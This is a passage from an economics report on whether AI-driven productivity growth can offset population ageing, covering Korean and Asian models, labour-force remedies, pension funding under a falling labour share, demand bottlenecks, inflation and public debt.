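The formula leaves out two effects that could make the gain larger. First, when machines become more useful, firms buy more of them, which raises output further. In the best Korean scenario, total factor productivity rises by 3.2% but output rises by 12.6%. Second, AI can speed up research and so create products and methods that aren't on any list of today's tasks. The Korea chapter in Lee and McKibbin cites Aghion and Bunel's estimate that AI could add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to global productivity growth if it produces new ideas as well as improving existing work.

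The formula can also overstate the gain. Gambacorta and colleagues list Baumol's cost disease among the reasons why large gains in single tasks may not carry over to a whole economy.

### What happens if another country gains first?

Unlike these calculations, the SEACEN study covers AI's effect on investment between countries, because it uses models with more than one economy.

The Korea chapter, by Jae Won Lee and three colleagues, uses a model of two economies, Korea and a foreign one based on the United States. People in the model start work at 25, retire at 60 and may live to 99. They save for retirement, and some of their savings go abroad. Given population projections and past trends in productivity, the model roughly reproduces the fall in Korea's growth since 2000 and projects growth below 1% a year by the 2040s. With the birth rate and life expectancy of 1991, growth in 2040 would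 be 1.3 percentage points higher.

The BIS study represents AI as an extra 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year for 50 years, starting in 2025. If Korea gets this gain, investment there becomes more profitable, foreign money flows in and growth rises. If only the United States gets it, Korean savers invest more in the United States, Korean firms have less capital, and Korea's growth is slightly lower than it would be without AI.

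Half a point of productivity growth adds more than half a point to output growth, because firms respond by investing. In standard growth theory, the long-run effect is the productivity gain divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 51.7%, that is about 1 point, which is less than the 1.3 points that demographic change takes away. This supports the other Korean study, in which AI makes up for much, but not all, of the loss of total output.

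The result for a gain in America alone is probably too pessimistic, because AI is unlikely to benefit only one country. The model also doesn't treat chips as a separate industry. Chang and colleagues report that Korea makes about 20% of the world's semiconductors by sales, and they cite industry forecasts that AI will help double global chip sales to $1 trillion by 2030. An American AI boom could therefore draw investment away from Korea and still raise Korean exports.

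In the Malaysia chapter, researchers at the country's central bank used a larger model with several countries and industries. They found that widespread use of AI eventually offsets the effect of ageing on potential output, which is what the economy can produce without overheating. In the model, if Malaysia adopts AI later than its competitors, its exporters lose business and output falls at first. Growth then gradually recovers as workers and capital move into industries that serve the home market.

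Lee and McKibbin's chapter reviews earlier research and does not make a new estimate. They conclude that ageing does not by itself lower living standards, and that countries can cushion much of its effect by investing in both skills and AI.

### Are the fastest-ageing countries ready for AI?

Georgieva's optimism about Asia depends on countries across the region adopting AI evenly. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index gives some idea of how likely that is. It scores countries on digital infrastructure, innovation and links to the world economy, skills and labour policies, and regulation. The table combines the index with Lee and McKibbin's population projections and starts with the country where the share of older people is projected to rise most.

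| | Aged 65 and over, 2023 | Aged 65 and over, 2050 | Readiness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 18.3% | 39.7% | Above the average for advanced economies |
| China | 14.3% | 30.9% | Above the average for emerging economies |
| Thailand | 14.7% | 29.6% | Above the average for emerging economies |
| Singapore | 13.1% | 26.8% | Highest in the world |
| Vietnam | 8.6% | 20.0% | Just above the average for emerging economies |
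| Sri Lanka | 11.7% | 20.3% | Below the average for emerging economies |
| Japan | 29.6% | 37.5% | Above the average for advanced economies |
| Papua New Guinea | 3.3% | 7.4% | Lowest of the Asia-Pacific economies compared |

In Asia, the countries that most need AI to replace missing workers are generally better prepared for it than the rest. The least prepared, such as Papua New Guinea, Laos and Nepal, are young and will have plenty of workers for decades. Uneven adoption would make Asia more unequal, but it wouldn't prevent Korea, Japan or Singapore from benefiting. Countries in the middle, such as Thailand, Vietnam and Sri Lanka, are most at risk because they are ageing quickly and lack the skills and infrastructure of their richer neighbours.

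Emerging Europe has the same problem. Beata Javorcik, chief economist of the EBRD, says its countries "are getting old before getting rich". When the median age there reached 37, output per person was about $10,000, a quarter of what it had been in advanced economies at the same median age, according to the EBRD.

Krishna Srinivasan, who heads the IMF's Asia and Pacific department, says emerging economies have fewer jobs exposed to AI and are less able to benefit from it. He estimates that reforms to raise skills and productivity could bring adoption forward by a decade or more. If AI adds half a point a year to growth, a ten-year delay leaves a country about 5% poorer by the end of the delay. That is more than half of the OECD's average loss from ageing over three decades.

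A high score on the index doesn't guarantee a gain either. Korea ranks third in the world for innovation and economic integration, but scores slightly below the typical advanced economy on skills and labour policies. It is weak at moving people between jobs, and how much AI can help an ageing country depends heavily on that. Ageing could also slow the spread of the technology meant to offset it, for the reasons André and Schief give in *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*.

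### What productivity figures show so far

Korea is a good place to look for early gains because so many of its workers use AI. Asia Business Daily's *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch*, which covers research the Bank of Korea published in June 2026, reports that these workers save an average of 3.8% of their working hours, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The researchers, Donghyun Seo, Samil Oh and Jongwon Yoon, estimate that this could raise productivity by about 1 percentage point, but they found no increase in real output. Kim, in *Bank of Korea report*, adds that the correlation between time saved and output growth was zero.

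The research note *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가?* ("Does AI adoption raise productivity?") shows no significant change in the trend of Korea's output per hour over the past three years, and no clear improvement yet in the productivity statistics of other major advanced economies.

The national trend is weak evidence against AI. A gain of 1% over three years is about a third of a percentage point a year, which is hard to detect in figures that vary by more than that from year to year. The zero correlation is more worrying, because it suggests that the time people save isn't turning into extra work. If an accountant finishes a report two hours early and the firm has nothing else for her to do, she has an easier week but output stays the same. To make up for missing workers, the firm has to take on more clients with the same staff or serve the same clients with fewer people.

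Seo, Oh and Yoon recommend that firms redesign their work, reassign jobs and reward results. Such changes take years, and firms also had to make them before earlier general-purpose technologies raised productivity. AI has also improved greatly since these workers started using it. The Korean results are therefore weak evidence of how large the gain will eventually be, but they are evidence against forecasts that assume time savings will quickly become output.

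Another weakness of the OECD's upper estimate is that it assumes AI spreads as fast as earlier information technology, which had very different effects in different places. Bassanini and colleagues note that this technology revived productivity growth in a few countries for almost two decades from the 1990s. In much of continental Europe and Asia, productivity growth kept slowing despite the same technology, and several of those countries now have some of the oldest populations in the world.

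### Later retirement, women's work and migration

The other main remedies raise the share of people who work. Bassanini and colleagues estimated how much each could add to yearly growth in output per person between 2024 and 2060, assuming each change is complete by 2060, or by 2030 for migration. They expect ageing to reduce this growth by 0.4 percentage points.

| Change | Typical gain, points a year | Where the gain is largest |
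|---|---|---|
| Older people leave work as slowly as in the best 10% of OECD countries | About 0.2 | 0.4 or more in some European countries |
| Women are as likely to work as men | 0.2 | 0.6 in Colombia |
| Employed women work as many hours as men | 0.16 | 0.25 or more in countries such as Germany and the Netherlands |
| High net migration instead of none | 0.13 | 0.25 in countries such as Italy and Greece |

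In France, Italy and Spain, keeping older people in work could by itself make up for the whole slowdown, but it would take a very large change. In France and Italy, the share of people aged 60 to 64 who work would have to rise by at least 20 percentage points.

Later retirement can help much less in Korea and Japan, where more than 20% of people aged 65 and over already work. Bassanini and colleagues estimate that it could add less than 0.05 points a year there. Korea is also among the countries that stand to lose the most from ageing, and because longer careers could offset so little of that loss, AI matters more there than in France or Italy.

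Andre and colleagues looked at a more modest change, in which people work longer only as their health improves. They assumed that for each year added to life expectancy, older people would be as likely to work as people two-thirds of a year younger are now. This would cut the OECD's average loss of almost 8% by more than half. Countries could make up the rest by employing more people in younger age groups. If every country matched the average employment rates of the five best performers for each age and sex, most would offset the entire loss.

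The gains from raising women's employment are realistic in size but would be hard to achieve in full. The share of working-age women with a job would have to rise from 67% to about 82%, and only about a quarter of that increase is likely to happen without new policies. Women in OECD countries do about four hours of unpaid care and housework a day, compared with two for men. Men, paid carers or public services would have to take over some of this work if women did more paid work.

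Migration does more for total output and for industries that lack staff than for output per person, because migrants add to the population as well as to the workforce. The 0.13-point gain in the table compares high migration with none at all, so the gain is smaller for a country that already has many migrants. Countries also cannot all raise their net migration at once, because people who move to one country leave another.

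Higher birth rates would come too late. Even if fertility in the OECD rose to replacement level by 2035, which is very unlikely, the effect on output per person by 2060 would be small.

The EBRD's Javorcik calls longer working lives the biggest lever for emerging Europe, ahead of migration and AI. Part of her reasoning is political. According to the EBRD's report, most countries wouldn't accept enough migration to make up for falling births, and most citizens are "ambivalent" about using more AI to raise productivity. Later retirement is also unpopular, but governments control the pension age directly. Her ranking is therefore a judgement about what governments can do and doesn't show that AI's potential gain is smaller.

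In ING's *Doomed by demographics?* (2026), chief economist Marieke Blom reports that labour force participation rose by 23 percentage points among Europeans aged 60 to 65 and by six points among women between 2009 and 2023. Official projections that allow for later retirement and better education show total hours worked in Europe falling by 9% between 2022 and 2070, or less than 0.2% a year.

Blom contrasts this with a fall of 0.7% a year in the working-age population, but that figure covers the decades up to 2050, when the decline is steepest. Part of the gap between the two rates therefore comes from the difference in period, not from people working more. Even so, longer careers have already had a larger effect on Europe's labour supply than AI has so far had on national productivity figures.

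### How much would be left for AI to do?

Bassanini and colleagues also calculated that output per person would grow 0.9% a year instead of 0.6% if countries achieved two-thirds of the potential from older workers, women and migration together. That would make up for about 70% of the slowdown, and AI would have to add only about 0.1 percentage points a year to cover the rest. Acemoglu's estimate of AI's contribution, one of the lowest, is more than half of that.

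If governments did nothing, AI would have to add the full 0.4 points. That is within the range of the more optimistic estimates but almost six times Acemoglu's. Much of the argument about whether AI can offset ageing is therefore about what else countries will do. The OECD is more pessimistic about AI alone than Georgieva is, but by its figures even a small gain from AI could be enough alongside ambitious reforms.

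Both calculations assume that output per worker would otherwise keep growing as fast as it did in 2006–19. In most OECD countries this growth has been slowing for decades. If it keeps slowing, part of AI's gain will go towards making up for the slowdown, and less will be left to offset ageing.

Jong-Wha Lee, who co-wrote the SEACEN study, makes a similar case for combining remedies in slides for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. He estimates that a package of more and better-trained workers, more machines and faster technological progress, of which AI is only one part, could add about 1 percentage point to Korea's growth and offset the effect of ageing.

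### Which remedies work well with AI?

Higher employment and higher productivity multiply each other. If 5% more people work and each produces 5% more, output rises by 10.25%. In principle, then, every remedy that brings people into work adds to the gain from AI, but in practice this depends on whether AI takes over the jobs those people would do.

Later retirement fits well with AI in jobs that reward experience. Lee and McKibbin argue that AI can reduce the physical and mental strain of many jobs and make flexible work easier, which would help people stay in work longer. In one of the Korea chapter's scenarios, AI also makes productivity peak later in life, which has the same effect as adding workers. Training supports both later retirement and the use of AI, because older people need it to stay employable and firms need it to get more out of AI.

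AI adoption and a higher pension age conflict when AI replaces older people who can't find other work. Chang and colleagues followed Koreans who had been out of work. Among people whose previous jobs were exposed to AI but also complementary to it, 35% of older workers found a similar job within a year, compared with 43% of mid-career workers. Of the older people whose previous jobs AI could replace, only 25% found work with little exposure to AI, and almost none returned to an exposed job. A higher pension age could make people like them wait longer for a pension without extending their careers.

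Bringing more women into paid work has a similar mix of risks and benefits. Korean women are more likely than men to have jobs that are highly exposed to AI, split about evenly between those it could replace and those it complements. Women drawn into clerical work would compete with AI, while AI would complement the work of those who became doctors or managers. When more women do paid work, demand also rises for childcare and elder care, where machines can do little of the hands-on work.

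Migration competes with automation most directly. Ageing countries bought more robots because they were short of production workers, and recruiting those workers abroad would weaken the incentive. A factory that hires a welder from abroad, for example, may well put off buying a robot. Blom argues more generally that plentiful labour can slow innovation. This matters much less in care, because nursing homes have no machine that could wash and feed residents in place of a carer.

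## Would higher output also pay for pensions and keep prices stable?

Higher output makes pensions and health care more affordable for a country as a whole, but a government that relies on payroll taxes may collect little of the gain. Inflation could rise before it falls, because firms are already spending heavily on AI while most of the extra output is still to come.

### When output rises and wages fall

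Many rich countries pay for pensions, and often for health care, largely with taxes on wages. The United States, for example, funds most of its public pensions with a 12.4% payroll tax. Automation can move income from wages to the profits, interest and rent that owners of capital receive. Output can then grow while the income subject to payroll tax shrinks.

Suppose machines raise a country's output by 10%, the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers) falls from 60% to 54%, and the payroll tax stays at 20%.

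| $ billion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 110 |
| Total wages | 60 | 59.4 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 50.6 |
| Payroll tax revenue | 12 | 11.88 |

The economy is 10% larger, but wages and payroll tax revenue are 1% lower. If the labour share had fallen only to 54.5%, revenue would have stayed the same but still shrunk as a share of the economy.

Suppose the payroll tax pays only for pensions and the number of pensioners rises by 20%, while the number of workers doesn't change. Paying each pensioner the same amount as before would cost $14.4 billion. The tax rate needed depends on whether pensions are linked to prices, which are stable here, or to the average wage.

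| | Rate if pensions follow prices | Rate if pensions follow wages |
|---|---|---|
| Output doesn't grow | 24% | 24% |
| Output grows 10%, labour share stays at 60% | 21.8% | 24% |
| Output grows 10%, labour share falls to 54% | 24.2% | 24% |

If pensions follow prices, growth allows a lower tax rate, but only if workers share in it. When the labour share falls to 54%, the rate has to be slightly higher than if output hadn't grown at all. If pensions follow wages, the rate is always 24%, because pensions rise and fall in proportion to wages. In the last row, this means each pension falls by 1% even though the country is richer.

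The OECD similarly says that, at its projected dependency ratio for 2060, each person of working age would have to support themselves and provide about half the income of a retired person. Higher productivity would give workers more income, but the fraction stays the same if pensions rise in line with wages. AI could also reduce the number of people who pay into pensions, a risk that Development Asia's *Asia's Graying Workforce* raises for pension systems in Asia.

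### Other ways to pay

With the payroll tax still at 20%, the country in the example is $2.52 billion short of the $14.4 billion it needs. A 5% tax on income from capital would cover this. Without the extra output, the gap would be slightly smaller, at $2.4 billion, but the tax would have to be 6% because owners of capital would earn less. Higher output therefore helps to pay for pensions if the government can tax the people who receive it.

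Taxing capital is harder in practice. Companies can move profits abroad, and some of their owners live there. A tax that makes new machines less profitable could also reduce the investment meant to make up for missing workers. Governments can limit this harm by letting firms deduct what they spend on equipment, but they then collect less tax while firms are investing heavily.

A consumption tax, such as value added tax, is harder to avoid by moving profits. If households in the example spend $85 billion, a rate of about 3% would close the gap. Retired people would pay part of the tax and so fund some of their own pensions. However, if the tax raises prices and pensions rise with them, the government gains less than it expected. Owners who save most of their income would pay little until they spent it.

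Another option is for more people to own capital, which would protect workers' incomes when profits grow faster than wages, but a payroll tax would still collect nothing from their dividends. A pension fund could solve this problem by owning shares itself. If a fund owned 20% of the capital in the example, its income would rise from $8 billion to $10.12 billion, which would cover most of the gap. It could also own foreign shares, so Korean pensioners could benefit from American AI profits even if Korean firms fell behind.

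A country without such a fund has to save for years to build one while still paying today's pensions. By then, share prices may already reflect the expected profits from AI. AI firms made up 24% of the US stock market's value in 2022 and 40% in 2025, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. If the price of those firms halved, a fund that owned the whole market would lose 20%, even if no other share fell. Pension funds are therefore a better answer for countries that already have large ones, such as the Netherlands, than for those that pay pensions from current taxes.

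### The falling labour share in the United States

American employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country, in the third quarter of 2026. Raw Story's *US reaches grim milestone as workers grab 'slimmest slice' since Great Depression* (2026) credits the figure to Commerce Department data. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half of that income.

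The share fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). In one year, the income that a payroll tax can cover shrank by 3.5% relative to the economy. Unlike in the example, total pay didn't shrink, because the economy was growing quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, pay rose by 2.6%, about as fast as prices or slightly slower, according to Roytburg (2026) in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*. She adds that the tax base may grow much more slowly than the economy.

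A separate official measure covers only businesses outside farming. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports that the labour share on this measure was between 60% and 66% for much of the postwar period, 55.3% at the start of 2025 and 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The levels differ, but both measures have fallen sharply since early 2025.

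The decline began in the early 2000s, before the AI boom that might seem to explain it. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the low share largely predate that boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment. Economists also blame workers' weaker bargaining power and changes in how business income is recorded, but they disagree about how much each matters.

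*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, New York Fed, 2026) found that the fall in labor's share of income after the pandemic followed a pattern similar to those around recessions before 2000. The share also fell within industries, so the growth of industries that pay out little of their income in wages can't explain the decline, but automation inside each industry could. The industry comparison ends in 2024, before the latest steep fall, so it offers little evidence about AI's role since then.

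The economics blogger econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, points out that a falling labor share is unusual when unemployment is low, because workers can normally push for higher pay. This suggests that something has weakened workers' bargaining position, but AI is only one possible cause. Company profits from current production rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the US statistics agency BEA, and higher oil prices may have contributed.

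Income that doesn't go to employees includes rent as well as profit, and gross domestic income counts even the rent that homeowners would earn if they let their homes. Between early 2015 and early 2026, rental income grew by 92% and wages by 68%, according to ITIF's *The false panic over workers declining share of income*. This also affects tax revenue, because homeowners receive no cash from this imputed rent and governments rarely tax it.

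The American figures are good evidence that payroll tax revenue can grow more slowly than the economy, whatever the cause, but they only weakly support the claim that AI has already moved income from workers to owners on a large scale.

### Could AI run out of customers?

If automation moves a lot of income away from workers, it could also weaken the growth that was supposed to pay for pensions. Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, an economist at the BIS, makes this argument in an October 2026 working paper, *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*.

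Workers spend most of what they earn, while owners of capital save and invest more. As machines take over tasks, income shifts from workers to owners, so investment rises as a share of output and consumption falls. But firms invest in AI to sell more goods and services or to make them more cheaply. If they expect the consumer market to shrink, automating the next task may no longer be profitable. Productivity then stops growing because firms lack customers, even though the technology could still improve.

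The earlier example shows how far the labour share would have to fall before firms' market shrank. Suppose workers spend everything they earn and owners spend half. Consumption is $80 billion at the start, when output is $100 billion. When output grows to $110 billion and the labour share falls to 54%, consumption rises to $84.7 billion. Consumption's share of output falls from 80% to 77%, but firms still have a bigger market. Consumption would drop below $80 billion only if the labour share fell below about 45%. With a labour share of 40%, consumption would be $77 billion.

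In its June annual report, the BIS used a model by Rungcharoenkitkul to compare four possible futures. The model has two kinds of household, workers and owners, and firms that invest in automation only when they expect it to be profitable. Without a large effect from AI, output grows by 2% a year. With a demand bottleneck, growth first rises above this rate and later falls below it as automation stalls.

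The model shows that a bottleneck is possible, but not that it is likely. The result depends on how much AI profits rely on consumers, how quickly competition reduces those profits and how fast AI equipment becomes obsolete, all of which are uncertain. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economics blogger aleximas found that AI would shrink an economy only under assumptions that are probably too extreme. But he thinks job losses could keep growth towards the low end of current forecasts, a concern similar to Rungcharoenkitkul's.

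A bottleneck also seems unlikely soon. In the mildest of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and barely raises unemployment, so businesses would lose few customers.

### Retired people as customers

Retired people have no jobs to lose to automation, so they would not cut their spending for that reason. The BIS model does not treat them as a separate group. Whether a larger retired population would prevent a bottleneck depends on where its income comes from.

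If payroll taxes fund pensions, retired people spend money that workers would otherwise have spent, so having more pensioners doesn't raise total consumption. If total wages fall, workers and pensioners have less to share.

Retired people who live on investments help more, because they spend capital income that other owners might save. Suppose they own half the capital in the example and spend everything it earns, while the other owners still spend half. Consumption then starts at $90 billion. If output rises to $110 billion and the labour share falls to 40%, consumption grows to $93.5 billion instead of shrinking.

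Taxing capital to pay for pensions has a similar effect. If a capital owner would have spent 50 cents of a dollar and a pensioner would spend all of it, moving that dollar to the pensioner adds 50 cents to consumption. The tax could therefore pay for pensions and give AI firms more customers, as long as it didn't discourage too much investment.

Two things limit how much retired people's spending can help. Many save some of their income in case they live to 95 or need years of care, or to leave money to their children. They also spend more on hands-on care, which gives firms less reason to invest in AI than spending on insurance or entertainment does.

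### Does ageing raise or lower inflation?

Central banks care about ageing and AI because they try to keep inflation low and stable, usually at about 2% a year. They raise interest rates when people and firms want to buy more than the economy can produce, and cut them when demand is weak. The natural rate, or r-star, is the interest rate at which demand matches supply and inflation stays stable. Nobody can observe it directly, and economists disagree about how ageing affects it.

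Charles Goodhart, a former Bank of England policymaker, and Manoj Pradhan argued in *The Great Demographic Reversal* (2020) that ageing will raise inflation and interest rates. Workers produce more than they consume, while retired people consume without producing. In the hypothetical town, the number of workers fell by 10% while the population stayed the same. If residents still want to buy as much as before, demand exceeds what the town can produce. Scarce workers can also bargain for higher wages, which firms pass on in prices. And as more people retire and spend their savings, less money is available to lend, so interest rates rise.

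The opposing view is that ageing lowers both inflation and interest rates. People who expect to live longer save more while they work, and a shrinking workforce needs fewer offices and machines. Interest rates fall because there are more savings and fewer investments to put them into. The weak demand that Eggertsson, Lancastre and Summers blame for slower growth in ageing countries after 2008 would also keep inflation low. Japan is the best-known example, with very low inflation and interest rates for decades as its population aged.

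Goodhart and Pradhan reply that Japan aged while workers were plentiful elsewhere, especially in China, so Japanese firms could produce abroad and imports stayed cheap. Producing abroad and importing cheaply will be harder when most large economies are ageing at once. The objection is reasonable, but one country's history can't settle the question.

The two views also fit different stages of ageing. People save most in the years before they retire, so a large group of people in their 50s pushes interest rates down. Once they retire, they save less and may start to spend their savings. Many people in rich countries are now reaching retirement, which makes Goodhart and Pradhan's case stronger for the coming decades than it was for the past three. Longer lives weaken their case, because people have to save for more years of retirement.

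If machines replace the missing workers, the town can produce as much as before and wages are less likely to rise, which weakens the case for higher inflation. The town also has to buy the machines, so investment rises instead of falling along with the number of workers, and the case for low interest rates is weaker too.

Even if ageing pushes up prices, central banks can still meet their inflation targets by raising interest rates. Ageing may therefore raise mortgage costs and government interest bills more than it raises inflation.

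### AI adds demand before it adds supply

AI has a similar timing problem, because building data centres takes workers, electricity and equipment now, while the productivity gains come later. Aldasoro and colleagues report that US spending on data centres, their equipment and factories for IT hardware has reached 0.8% of gross domestic product (GDP). Higher share prices also make households that own shares feel richer, so they spend more.

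Aldasoro and colleagues therefore expect that AI could raise inflation before lowering it. Suppose AI adds 1% to demand straight away, adds nothing to supply for two years and then adds 0.5% a year. Demand exceeds supply until the fourth year, when the two match. After that, supply exceeds demand and inflation slows, unless households and firms spend the extra income as quickly as they earn it.

In standard economic models, AI tends to raise inflation because households expect to be richer and start spending before their income rises. The effect is weaker, and may reverse, if productivity grows faster than households expected or if they save more because they fear for their jobs.

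Much of this extra demand goes abroad. When an American company imports a server, the purchase counts as investment, but the import is subtracted from GDP, so the two cancel out. According to Roytburg, American net imports of large computers rose from about $50 billion a year through 2023 to $450 billion a year in 2026. Korea is one of the countries that gain from higher chip prices. But five firms accounted for 43% of its export earnings in early 2026, so the Korean government may need to tax profits if it wants the boom to help pay for pensions.

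Inflation figures can't yet show how large AI's effect on prices is. US consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the BEA, during an oil shock that the BIS attributes to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Excluding food and energy, the rate was 3.6%, but higher oil prices also raise the prices of other goods.

AI's long-run effect on interest rates depends on the scenario. Hernández de Cos (2026), the head of the BIS, described three scenarios from the bank's annual report in a speech in Mumbai, *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*. The table also includes the report's baseline.

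| Scenario | Growth | Natural interest rate | Pressure on inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes little | 2% a year | As before | As before |
| Limited productivity boost | Permanently higher by a fixed amount | Higher | Up |
| AI improves itself | Keeps accelerating | Higher | Up |
| Demand bottleneck | Higher at first, then below 2% | Higher at first, then lower than before AI | Down once the bottleneck takes hold |

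Higher productivity pushes inflation up in two of these scenarios because firms want to invest more when machines become more useful, and people spend more when they expect higher incomes. If demand grows faster than supply, prices rise even though the economy can produce more. Roytburg reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh instead expect an AI productivity boom to push prices down. That could happen later, but it would be risky to set interest rates now as if the extra supply had already arrived.

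If central banks overestimate how much AI has added to supply, they will keep interest rates too low and let inflation rise, and if they underestimate it, they will keep rates too high and cause unnecessary job losses. Aldasoro and colleagues recommend changing rates gradually as evidence comes in.

The labour share, or workers' share of income, also matters to central banks. *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (Cho and Williams, 2026) presents a model in which lasting changes that affect the natural rate of interest also affect the labour share, and through it wages and prices. Central banks may therefore misjudge inflation if they study interest rates and the labour share separately.

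### Interest rates and public debt

Higher interest rates could also take back some of what governments gain from AI. Apart from one-off items, the yearly change in a country's debt relative to GDP is roughly

change in debt ratio = (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio + primary deficit

The primary deficit is what a government spends beyond its revenue, excluding interest payments. According to the BIS, it has averaged 1.9% of GDP in advanced economies since 2022, after adjusting for booms and recessions, up from 1.1% over the previous two decades.

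Suppose a country with that deficit has debt equal to 100% of GDP, and its interest rate and growth rate are both 4% before adjusting for inflation. Its debt ratio rises by 1.9 points a year. If AI adds half a point to growth and the interest rate doesn't change, the ratio rises by about 1.4 points a year. But if the interest rate also rises by half a point, the benefit disappears as the government replaces its old debt with debt at the higher rate.

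Extra tax revenue could still reduce the deficit, but only if the government taxes the income that AI creates. Spending on older people increases it. If care makes up 15% of what people buy and its price rises by 6% a year while other prices rise by 1.3%, overall inflation is 2%, which is on target. But a government that pays for care would see the cost double in about 12 years, even if it provides no more care than today.
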